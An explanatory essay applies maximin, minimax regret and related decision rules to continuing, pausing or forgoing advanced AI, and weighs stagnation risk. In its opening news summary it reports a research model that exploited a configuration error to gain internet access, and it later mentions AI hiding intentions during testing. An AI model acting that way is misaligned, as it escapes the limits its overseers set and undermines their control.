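# Maximin, minimax regret and risk-weighted choice applied to continuing frontier AI development

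## What is being decided, and what are the three rules?

Maximin, minimax regret and risk-weighted expected utility are rules for choosing between courses of action when nobody knows how each will turn out. They are alternatives to the standard advice of decision theory, which is to pick the option that does best on average, and all three can lead to more cautious choices. The choice here is whether to continue developing advanced AI, meaning AI at or beyond human level across most cognitive work, which is the aim of frontier development. One feared result of such AI is human extinction, but whether a cautious rule favours stopping also depends on how badly the world might go without AI.

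By late 2026, two frontier AI companies had paused or delayed training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) by at least six weeks. Its chief executive called the delay "very substantial", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic moved the start to January 2027 and continued small-scale internal research in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

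The same companies' leaders had been publicly asking for a slower pace, but not for a stop. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called building too fast reckless, but held that not building at all would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describing stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control in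 building it.

That last declaration ranks two outcomes, and most people would probably rank them the same way. But this ranking does not settle what to do before anyone knows which outcome each option will bring, and decision rules are meant for that problem.

### Options, states and utilities

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), a paper mostly about missing data, summarizes the standard framework. A chooser picks from a set C of options without knowing which of a set S of states the world is in. Choosing option c in state s produces an outcome, and a function assigns that outcome a number, its utility, written here as u(c, s).

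Three options matter most. Build means continuing to develop advanced AI now, Pause means stopping for a limited time and resuming if tests show the technology to be safe, and Forgo means giving it up for good. The simple version of the problem assumes that a single chooser makes this decision for every developer in the world. No such chooser existed in 2026. In July of that year, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field deliberately, and that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's 11-day pause involved only one developer, so it was a different option from Pause as defined here, with different outcomes.

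The states are three as well:

- Safe: AI turns out well, and the world would also have held up without it.
- Unsafe: AI as now built ends in extinction.
- Decline: AI turns out well, and the world without it would have declined.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a term that also covers the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Decline is deliberately vaguer. It might be stagnation, meaning a long or permanent halt in technological and economic progress, or a disaster that AI would have helped to prevent. Permanent stagnation could itself count as an existential catastrophe, so decline can include both disappointing and catastrophic futures.

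The definition of Unsafe includes the words "as now built" to answer an objection from Amodei, who rejects the picture of AI as a throw of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, so the question is how to build as well as whether to build. He is surely right that the risk is not fixed. But a decision table can include a more careful way of building as another option with its own row, while the states record what AI would do if developers built it in the present way. His objection does mean that a verdict on Build does not apply to every possible way of building.

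### Risk, uncertainty and the distrust of averages

If the chooser can attach a probability p(s) to each state, the standard rule is to maximise expected utility, the average of an option's utilities weighted by their probabilities, Σ p(s) u(c, s). A casino can do this with a roulette wheel, and a life insurer can come close with mortality tables. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for such cases and used "uncertainty" for those in which nobody can measure the chances. Knightian uncertainty here means that one can list the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. In intermediate cases, one can defend a range of probabilities but no single figure.

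Some theorists think nothing falls into Knight's category. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a rational person's choices always reveal subjective probabilities, and Milton Friedman followed him. Anyone who makes a decision about AI does act as though some odds were right, but that doesn't make those odds any good. Almost anybody can be led to give a number on almost any subject, so getting one is no reason to stake much on it.

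In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls the opposite vice "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. He attributes it partly to incentives, since an impatient public rewards analysts who offer simple analyses and firm recommendations. His cases come from economics and medicine, where some data exist. The worry seems stronger for advanced AI, because there is no record of earlier attempts from which to estimate a frequency. A reported 12 per cent chance of extinction may be a considered judgement, but the second digit adds very little information.

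People also reject averages for a reason that would apply even if the probabilities were sound. Suppose a future spread across the galaxy would be worth a million times as much as one good century on Earth. Then a plan with one chance in 100,000 of bringing about that future has ten times the expected value of a plan certain to deliver the good century. Many people would still refuse the gamble, and philosophers call the willingness to take it fanaticism. In the AI debate, such arguments can support either building, to reach the vast future, or stopping, to avoid losing it, which weakens confidence in them.

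It is less clear that the cautious rules resolve this second complaint. Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities, so they cannot discount a remote disaster for being unlikely. Once a one-in-a-billion catastrophe is on the list of states, maximin treats it exactly like a likely one. The chooser has to do any discounting earlier, when drawing up the list. Dominitz and Manski treat drawing up that list as the main test of intelligence in a decision. On their account, a good list avoids both incredible certitude, which assumes things one does not know, and what they call nihilism, which throws away credible information and so lets too many states onto the list. They concede that "credible" and "realistic" are vague.

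### One table, two cautious verdicts

The table below sets extinction at 0 and success with AI at 100. The other numbers are invented only to show how the rules work.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Forgo | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Forgo yields 50 if the world without AI holds up and 10 if it declines, whatever AI would have done. The table omits a fourth state, in which AI would have led to extinction and the world without it would have declined, because including it would not change any of the verdicts on Build and Forgo. In that state, Build would yield 0 and Forgo 10.

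The first step, before applying any rule, is to check whether one option dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski describe a near consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option. Neither option dominates here, because Build does better in Safe and Decline while Forgo does better in Unsafe, so the choice needs a rule.

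**Maximin** picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It finds the smallest u(c, s) in each row and chooses the c for which that number is largest (max over c of min over s of u(c, s)). Build's worst outcome is 0 and Forgo's is 10, so maximin picks Forgo. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in a 1950 book. John Rawls, the political philosopher who did most to make it famous, thought it suitable only under special conditions. If the two options' worst outcomes were equal, maximin would not decide between them. A variant called leximin would break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on.

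Savage proposed **minimax regret** in 1951, in a review of Wald's book, because he found maximin too pessimistic. Regret here means the gap, in a given state, between what an option yields and what the best available option would have yielded. If b(s) is the highest utility that any option achieves in state s, the regret of option c in s is R(c, s) = b(s) − u(c, s). The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest (min over c of max over s of R(c, s)).

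In Safe, the best available result is 100, so Build has a regret of 0 and Forgo has a regret of 50. In Unsafe, the best is 50, from Forgo, so Build has a regret of 50. In Decline, the best is 100, so Forgo has a regret of 90.

| Regret | Safe | Unsafe | Decline | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Forgo | 50 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The largest regrets are 50 for Build and 90 for Forgo, and minimax regret picks Build.

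People recommend both maximin and minimax regret as prudent under uncertainty, but the two rules lead to opposite choices on the same six numbers. Maximin compares 0 with 10, regardless of how much a chooser gives up to avoid the 0. Minimax regret compares missed opportunities. On these figures, the regret is 90 for declining a technology that the world turns out to need and 50 for building one that kills everybody. The regret for extinction is only 50 because a world without AI scores 50, and that is the best outcome available in Unsafe.

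The exact value of the illustrative 10 matters little for these two rules. Maximin still picks Forgo with any figure above 0 in its place, and minimax regret still picks Build with any figure below 50. Deleting a whole column can matter more. Without Decline, the two largest regrets are both 50, so minimax regret cannot choose between the options, while maximin still picks Forgo, by 50 to 0. Without Unsafe, Build dominates, which settles the choice. Deleting Safe changes neither verdict, so the possibility that both paths go well does not affect either rule's choice. The table illustrates a general warning from Dominitz and Manski that the chosen action can vary markedly with the states listed, even when the options, the utilities and the rule stay the same.

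Pause is missing from the table because its outcomes depend on what people would learn during the pause. Its appeal is largely what economists call quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping an option open because one will learn something before having to decide. Adding a row for Pause can change how minimax regret ranks Build against Forgo, an effect known as menu dependence.

Dominitz and Manski think decision theory cannot determine which of the rules is right. They consider maximin, minimax regret and expected utility all reasonable procedures, none more intelligent than the others, and they regard the choice among them as a matter of the chooser's preferences. This view is common among economists, though a philosopher might want reasons for a preference when everyone else has to live with the result.

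### What averaging recommends

Expected utility is the benchmark from which the cautious rules depart. Let p be the probability that AI as now built ends in extinction and d the probability that the world would decline without it. On average, Build is worth 100(1 − p) and Forgo is worth 50 − 40d, so Build is better whenever p is less than 0.5 + 0.4d. (The same formula holds if both can happen together, provided that p and d each include the probability that they do.) If d is 10 per cent, the break-even chance of extinction is 54 per cent. Build is better by 90 to 46 if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and Forgo is better by 46 to 40 if it is 60 per cent.

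The tolerance for even odds of extinction comes from the illustrative numbers, above all the score of 50 for a decent world without AI. Someone who thinks such a world contains most of what is worth having might score it at 95. If that world is in no danger of decline, that person should build AI only if the chance of extinction is below 5 per cent. Ordinary averaging can therefore lead to very cautious choices too, so an argument for stopping AI need not rest on an unusual decision rule.

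**Risk-weighted expected utility**, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, stays closer to ordinary averaging than the other two rules. It keeps the probabilities but lets a chooser give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. For a gamble that yields a low utility x or, with probability p, a higher utility y, the ordinary average is x + p(y − x). Buchak's rule replaces p with r(p), where the function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. A cautious chooser has an r(p) smaller than p, and so gives the better result less weight than its probability. Because the rule needs probabilities, it is useful to people who think averaging neglects the danger in a gamble, but not to those who believe nobody can give probabilities for advanced AI.

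## When does maximin say to stop building?

Maximin appeals to people who distrust every published estimate of the danger from AI but still want governments to act on that danger. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) applies the rule this way. It responds to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (*AI Snake Oil*), who had argued that policymakers should ignore catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. Tokson, a law professor, replies that policymakers can use maximin when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, and he calls AI a prime example.

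Tokson argues for regulating AI development rather than abandoning it. The first step he had in mind was SB 1047, a California bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it delayed outweighed the harms, an exception that pure maximin does not allow.

Maximin also supports regulation less well than Tokson suggests. If we add a row called Regulate to the worked table, whose numbers are illustrative, it might yield 95 wherever Build yields 100, because safety rules would reduce the benefits somewhat. If the rules stopped every dangerous system, Regulate's worst outcome would be 95 and maximin would choose it. But nobody expects basic safety requirements to do that. If even one dangerous system could slip through, Regulate's worst outcome is extinction, at 0, and maximin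 ranks it level with Build, however much less likely the rules make extinction. Pause has the same problem if a dangerous system could pass the tests. Forgo's worst outcome is 10, so on these numbers maximin is a better argument for giving up AI than for regulating it, which is not how Tokson uses it.

### The conditions Rawls attached

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used maximin for one special problem, the choice of principles for a society by people who do not know what place in it they will occupy. He called it an unusual rule and thought it most plausible when three conditions hold together:

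- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He argued that people should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. He illustrated the idea with two options, the first bringing either $100 or a bullet and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the second because its worst outcome is less bad. Gardiner also required that the threats considered be credible, so that policy would not be based on far-fetched disasters. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met his tests, but *There is no core to precaution* (2009)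 disputes that his principle matches people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases.

Advanced AI easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since one of Build's outcomes is extinction. The condition about probabilities is harder to judge. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, counts AI among the risks that lack precise probabilities. Tokson agrees but thinks we can make a rough estimate by multiplying the chances that researchers build a supercapable AI, that it is misaligned with human interests, and that it then wipes out humanity. He finds precedents for each step. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, one system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

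Multiplying the three factors magnifies disagreement about them, though. One person might put them at 90, 60 and 70 per cent, which gives a 38 per cent chance of extinction, while another might put them at 50, 10 and 10 per cent, which gives 0.5 per cent. I have seen no record that rules out either set, and the results differ by a factor of about 75, so the condition seems roughly to hold.

Both sets of figures are invented, but real estimates also vary widely. This is a problem for Tokson, because the better his estimates are, the weaker the case for using maximin instead of ordinary averaging.

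The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Rawls's condition requires the chooser to care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. In the worked table, that minimum is the 10 of a world in decline, well below the 50 of a decent world without AI, so being content with the world as it is isn't enough. The chooser must care very little about the difference between 10 and 100, and hardly anyone is so indifferent. If Decline were off the list, the guaranteed minimum would rise to 50, and a contented person could plausibly meet the condition. Confidence that the world will hold up without AI therefore strengthens the case for stopping, both by improving Forgo's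 worst outcome and by making the gains from AI easier to give up.

The social theorist Jon Elster set a similar requirement in 1983, when he applied maximin to nuclear power. He thought the rule appropriate when a chooser can identify the worst case and the options have the same best consequences. Power stations may nearly meet the second condition, since electricity is the same whichever plant generates it, but Build and Forgo do not, because their best outcomes in the table are 100 and 50. Sunstein adds that nuclear power and modified crops now look badly out of date as examples, which he takes as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

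### Objections to the rule

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. One is that the argument from Rawls's conditions is trivial, because a society that can remove a danger of catastrophe while giving up almost nothing obviously should, and needs no special rule to justify doing so. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* argues more bluntly that maximin and uncertainty are irrelevant, since someone who finds worse outcomes unacceptable and has no interest in better ones will take the guaranteed minimum whatever the odds. Sunstein accepts that real cases are rarely so easy. He thinks the important question is whether to follow maximin when it means giving up a lot, which requires dropping Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. This is the only version of the question worth discussing for AI.

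Economists have long objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death, and maximin forbids taking it, however unlikely the crash and however good the job. Harsanyi wrote that the same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street or getting married. He thought it extremely irrational to let a possibility control a decision no matter how remote it is. He allowed that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same choice.

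Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities, which are absent under Knightian uncertainty. That seems right, and it makes the flight to Chicago a poor analogy for AI, since air travel has a long safety record. But he concedes that the objection can succeed when people know a range of probabilities. If the chance of a disaster is known only to lie between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, letting it override everything else would still be hard to defend. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, defends caution in a way that avoids this problem. She argues that people may give more attention to worse outcomes even when they know the probabilities precisely, and that they need not ignore better outcomes to do so.

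The other two objections are that Knightian uncertainty does not exist and that it is rare. The first draws on Savage and Friedman, who inferred probabilities from people's choices. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strangers, but that this would not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. He gives more weight to the second objection, because regulators can usually offer at least a range of probabilities. But he thinks exotic cases do arise, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

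Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020), however, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in most circumstances, because it is likely to reduce well-being. A society that spent heavily to remove one catastrophic danger of unknown probability might have nothing left to address a very bad one with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He therefore proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, while another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin picks the first, which is one point better in the worst case but five points worse in the best. That makes sense if the one point is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters.

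With the worked table's illustrative numbers, maximin recommends Forgo, which improves the worst case by 10 points but gives up 50 points in Safe and 90 in Decline. That is a poor trade by Sunstein's tests. A critic could fairly object that the table scores decline too close to extinction. If a declining world scored 45, maximin would still recommend Forgo, but stopping would look much more reasonable because it would raise the worst case by 45 points and lose at most 55 elsewhere.

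### How bad the world without AI could get

In his flight example, Harsanyi assumes, in brackets, that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon from anything except a plane crash. Without this assumption, the local job could end in death too, the two worst cases would be equal, and maximin would no longer recommend staying in New York. The case for Forgo depends on a similar assumption, that doing without AI cannot turn out as badly as building it.

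The table below changes one illustrative number in the worked example, Forgo's outcome in Decline.

| Build's worst outcome | Forgo's worst outcome | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Forgo | Forgo |
| 0 | 0 | Tie | Build |
| 0 | −10 | Build | Build |

A value of 10 means that a declining world is bad but better than extinction. A value of 0 means that it is as bad as extinction, perhaps because a disaster that AI would have prevented kills everybody. A value of −10 means that it is worse than extinction, as a permanent and brutal world dictatorship might be. Choosing between these rows requires evidence about stagnation and other existential risks, which a decision rule cannot provide.

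Adding a single, very unlikely state can change what maximin recommends. If we include every possible state, we must include one in which humanity forgoes AI and then dies in an asteroid impact that AI would have helped to prevent. Stefánsson notes that scientists can calculate the probability of a collision with good confidence, and for an impact on that scale it is tiny. Even so, including this state lowers Forgo's worst outcome to 0.

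Gardiner's demand for credible threats would probably exclude the asteroid. But the verdict would then depend more on which threats count as credible than on maximin. If the only credible threat of extinction comes from AI, maximin picks Forgo, and if there is also one that only AI could avert, the result is a tie. The natural test of credibility is a minimum probability, but applying it requires the probability estimates that people adopted maximin to avoid. Any test should apply equally to threats from AI and threats that AI could avert. If extinction by AI counts because nobody has ruled it out, an advocate of stopping cannot exclude an engineered pandemic in a world without AI on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be likely.

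Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) makes a related criticism of strong precautionary principles, which call for regulation against any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that, taken literally, they forbid every option, including inaction. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but also denies them good ones, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Maximin avoids this paralysis because it compares worst cases instead of forbidding every option that has one. It fails to give an answer only when the worst cases are equal.

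Leximin does give an answer then, because it compares the next-worst outcomes when the worst are equal. Build's outcomes from worst to best are 0, 100 and 100, and Forgo's, with its worst outcome at 0, are 0, 50 and 50. Build's next-worst outcome is 100 and Forgo's is 50, so leximin picks Build. This may surprise people who think of leximin as a cautious rule, but when both options can end in extinction, only the better outcomes can decide between them.

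The result is fragile because leximin, unlike maximin, depends on how finely one divides the states. Suppose someone splits Unsafe in two, according to whether AI kills everybody with a pathogen or by other means. Build's outcomes become 0, 0, 100 and 100, and Forgo's become 0, 50, 50 and 50. The next-worst outcomes are then 0 for Build and 50 for Forgo, so leximin picks Forgo, although the danger is the same.

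Some divisions are better justified than others. To assess Regulate, one might split Unsafe by whether the safety rules catch or miss the dangerous system. Build then yields 0 in both states, while Regulate yields 95 if the rules catch the system and 0 if they miss it, so leximin ranks Regulate above Build. This supports part of Tokson's argument, though with a different decision rule from the one he invoked.

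### When every option risks disaster

In 1980, the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed another way of choosing when no option is safe. His disaster avoidance principle selects the option with the lowest probability of disaster. His example was a superpower that risked nuclear war if it practised nuclear deterrence, but ran a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival, if it gave deterrence up. Kavka thought that neither expected utility nor maximin could handle such a choice very plausibly, and he used his principle to argue that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

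Kavka's principle brings probabilities back in, but a chooser only has to know which of them is greater. If a declining world counts as a disaster, the chooser compares p, the chance of extinction from AI, with d, the chance of decline without it, and takes the option with the lower chance of disaster, which is Build if p is smaller and Forgo if d is smaller. On the illustrative numbers, this rule is far less favourable to building than maximising expected utility is. With p at 20 per cent and d at 10 per cent, Build has the higher expected utility, by 80 to 46, but the choice under Kavka's principle is Forgo.

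The weakness of Kavka's principle here is that it treats all disasters alike. It implies choosing a 9 per cent chance of extinction over a 10 per cent chance of decline, even if people could live through the decline and eventually recover. McMahan (1986) describes the opposite reasoning about deterrence, in which someone who thinks domination is better than nuclear war accepts a higher chance of domination to make war less likely. Kavka's principle is more plausible when the disasters are about equally grave, but it is doubtful that extinction and stagnation are.

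The choice also depends on what counts as a disaster. Stefánsson discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's definition of a catastrophe as any outcome with utility at or below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 5, a declining world, with a utility of 10, is not a catastrophe, so Forgo carries no risk of one and Kavka's principle selects it whatever the value of d. If the threshold is 15, the choice depends on how p compares with d.

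In 2006, Peterson also proved two theorems showing that some precautionary rules conflict with modest requirements on rational choice. Stewart (2024) generalised both in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. One concerns a rule that rules out whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe and permits both if the chances are equal. Suppose two ways of building AI have the same chance of extinction, but one is more likely to produce a cure for cancer. The rule permits both. An ordinary requirement is that, all else being equal, we should make the worse outcome less likely, and this permits only the option more likely to produce the cure. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution could let other considerations break the tie.

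The other theorem is harder to avoid. It concerns a weaker rule, which rejects an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than its rival to cause a catastrophe, the chances are not negligible, and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other. If two options have the same possible outcomes and only one of those outcomes is catastrophic, the rule forbids the option that is sufficiently more likely to cause it, so the rule is inconsistent with accepting even one such trade-off. Someone who applied such a rule to AI would have to refuse any significant increase in the chance of extinction, however much accepting it improved the odds of a flourishing future over a mediocre one.

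Defenders of precaution had objected that Peterson assumed people could compare all outcomes in value and could say, without arbitrariness, exactly how much benefit offsets a given increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stewart's versions need neither assumption, and they allow for events whose likelihoods nobody can compare. He considers applying the two kinds of reasoning in sequence instead. A chooser would first keep every option that maximises expected utility on at least one permissible assignment of probabilities, then use a cautious rule to choose among those. Under that scheme, maximin could recommend stopping AI only if some permissible estimate of the danger were already high enough for Forgo to maximise expected utility.

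## Would a world without advanced AI stagnate, and is that a catastrophe?

In the worked table, Forgo yields an illustrative 10 if the world declines without advanced AI. Maximin favours stopping only if that number stays above 0, the score for extinction. One argument for putting it lower is that the world would stagnate, and it combines three claims:

- Economic and technological growth would stop without advanced AI.
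- Once growth stopped, it would not restart for a very long time, or ever.
- Lasting stagnation is about as bad as extinction.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the others. Economists have good evidence that growth is getting harder to sustain. There is much less evidence about how long a halt would last, and how bad a halt would be compared with extinction is mostly a question of values.

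### Why growth might stop

Economists usually trace long-run growth to new ideas, such as a better seed or a faster chip, because once one person has an idea, everybody can use it. That growth depends on the number of researchers and how productive each one is. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined a range of industries, products and firms and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. At that rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

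So far, research effort has risen fast enough to compensate. *Draft for comment*, an essay on these findings, points out that ideas becoming harder to find does not by itself imply stagnation. But a country cannot keep moving a larger share of its people into research for ever. According to a calculation quoted in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, temporary factors account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in the United States since the 1950s.

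In the long run, the number of researchers depends on the size of the population, which may start to shrink. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, cites United Nations figures from 2019 that put fertility at 1.8 births per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A stable population needs slightly more than two. If the population falls at a steady rate, the flow of new ideas dwindles with it, and income per person approaches a ceiling:

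long-run income ÷ present income = (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

Here g is the present growth rate of income per person and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. The number γ measures how strongly a larger population raises income through its ideas, and λ measures how much additional people add to the flow of ideas. Jones sets g and η at 1 per cent and takes γ to be about a third, based on the research-productivity estimates. If λ is 1, the ratio is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Across the values he considers, income levels off 60 to 90 per cent above today's. The slowdown is gradual, and in his examples the stock of ideas takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling.

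Everyone in this stagnant world is therefore considerably richer than people are now, but the population keeps shrinking. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, eight billion people would become about three billion in a century and one million in about 900 years. Jones calls this result the "Empty Planet". In his model, growth stops completely only if the population keeps shrinking towards zero. A constant population keeps having ideas, so its living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly.

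Jones says his results are not a forecast. People might live much longer, or groups with high birth rates might come to make up most of the population. He also mentions a worse possibility, that a shrinking population could lose knowledge it already had, and living standards would then fall.

### Would narrow AI be enough?

Forgo rules out advanced AI, but it could allow narrower systems that predict protein shapes or help engineers design chips. Jones suggests that automation and AI could keep living standards rising even as the population falls, but he does not say how capable the AI would have to be.

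If research productivity halves every 13 years and the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, narrow AI would have to raise each researcher's output by roughly 6 to 7 per cent every year to keep growth constant. A tool that doubled everyone's output once would offset about 11 years of these declines. A system that kept producing such gains in every field for decades would be hard to distinguish from the advanced AI that Forgo excludes.

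Constant growth is a demanding target, though, and a world that grew at half its present rate would not be stagnant. The world could also draw on more human researchers. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* mentions the talent missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. Narrow AI and better use of talent could plausibly postpone stagnation for several generations. It is much harder to say whether they could prevent it, since a population that never stopped shrinking would eventually cancel any one-off gain.

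### How long might stagnation last?

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation is a serious threat to humanity's long-term prospects. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 35 per cent, making it the most likely of the four paths he considered. Five forecasters from the Samotsvety group put the chance at 5 per cent, with a range from 1 to 10 per cent.

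These figures cover futures with and without advanced AI, but the worked table needs the chance of decline in a world that has given it up. MacAskill assigned about 33 per cent to a takeover by AI or to faster-than-exponential growth, which AI would probably drive. Without those futures, stagnation accounts for 35 of the remaining 67 points, or just over half. Samotsvety put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 per cent, barring an earlier catastrophe, so the same rough calculation gives about a quarter. Most of the disagreement was about whether AI would arrive, not how the world would do without it. The adjusted figures are still an imperfect guide, because a world that finds AI too hard to build may differ greatly from one that could build it but chooses not to.

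MacAskill also thought that stagnation could last a very long time. If it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 200 years and a 10 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand, its expected length is 1,180 years, of which the unlikely long case contributes 1,000. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether 10 per cent is a reasonable chance for something nobody has ever observed. For stagnation to last ten thousand years, every society on Earth would have to fail to restart growth for about twice the length of recorded history.

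A permanent plateau would be more believable if something were preventing growth. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, thinks that rapid social and technological change makes such a plateau look less imminent, but he allows that a stable global regime could block further technology. Enforcing a ban on AI could create such a regime, which is awkward for the ban's supporters.

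Even a temporary pause could become permanent. If an AI system might hide its intentions during testing, regulators may never be satisfied that development can safely resume. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in capability, which would give governments another reason to extend the pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor. The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 led to a lasting treaty in 1963. But biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

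A long ban would also become harder to enforce. If the price of computation kept halving every two to three years, as it roughly has since 1945, a policy that made chips a thousand times more expensive would lose its effect in 20 to 30 years. Governments might then have to monitor ordinary computers and research everywhere, which would probably require something close to a world government. After a few centuries of that, people might see a lack of technological change as natural and desirable.

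This is a good reason to write an end date or a clear test for resuming development into any pause. It is weaker as an argument that stopping AI leads to permanent stagnation, because a ban that is hard to enforce is less likely to last. If governments cannot maintain the ban, humanity gets advanced AI late. Stagnation would require them to maintain it for centuries, and even then progress in medicine, energy or farming could continue.

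### Getting stuck at a dangerous level of technology

MacAskill's main concern about stagnation is that a civilisation might stop progressing after inventing ways to destroy itself, such as nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, but before inventing adequate defences. If the chance of extinction stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk would be 18 per cent over two centuries and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

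*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this concern mathematically. The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time. Adding it up over all future time gives the cumulative risk X = ∫ δ dt, and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−X). In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. X then increases at each level by the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so moving through the levels faster reduces the total. If technology stops advancing for good at any level with a positive hazard rate, X grows without limit and the probability of survival is zero.

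The simplest version of the model gives no reason to expect higher levels of technology to be safer, so the paper adds a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. A richer society is willing to give up more to prevent deaths, as Works in Progress' *Securing Posterity* explains. In this version, society at first spends almost everything on consumption, and the danger rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose, so society spends more on safety and the danger falls. Faster growth makes this safer period arrive sooner.

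The effect can be small. In the paper's illustrative simulation, the present hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and pausing for ten years before resuming the same path would lower it by a similar amount. A ten-year pause that cut the risk of extinction from AI by just two percentage points would therefore improve humanity's chances overall, even though the model was designed to bring out the dangers of going slowly.

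The argument also needs several assumptions that fit advanced AI badly, most importantly that danger comes from having risky technologies and not from developing them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a version in which development itself is dangerous, like drawing balls from an urn when one of them might be deadly. There, complete stagnation is the safest path, and the effect of speeding up or slowing down is ambiguous. The danger in the worked table's Unsafe state is largely of this kind, because it arises when developers build AI.

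The model also assumes that all technology speeds up or slows down together, whereas Forgo holds back one technology while others advance. The paper gives an example in which safety measures improve at their own pace, and accelerating only the dangerous technologies reduces the chance of survival to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that, if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years of differential technological development (advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones) could be valuable.

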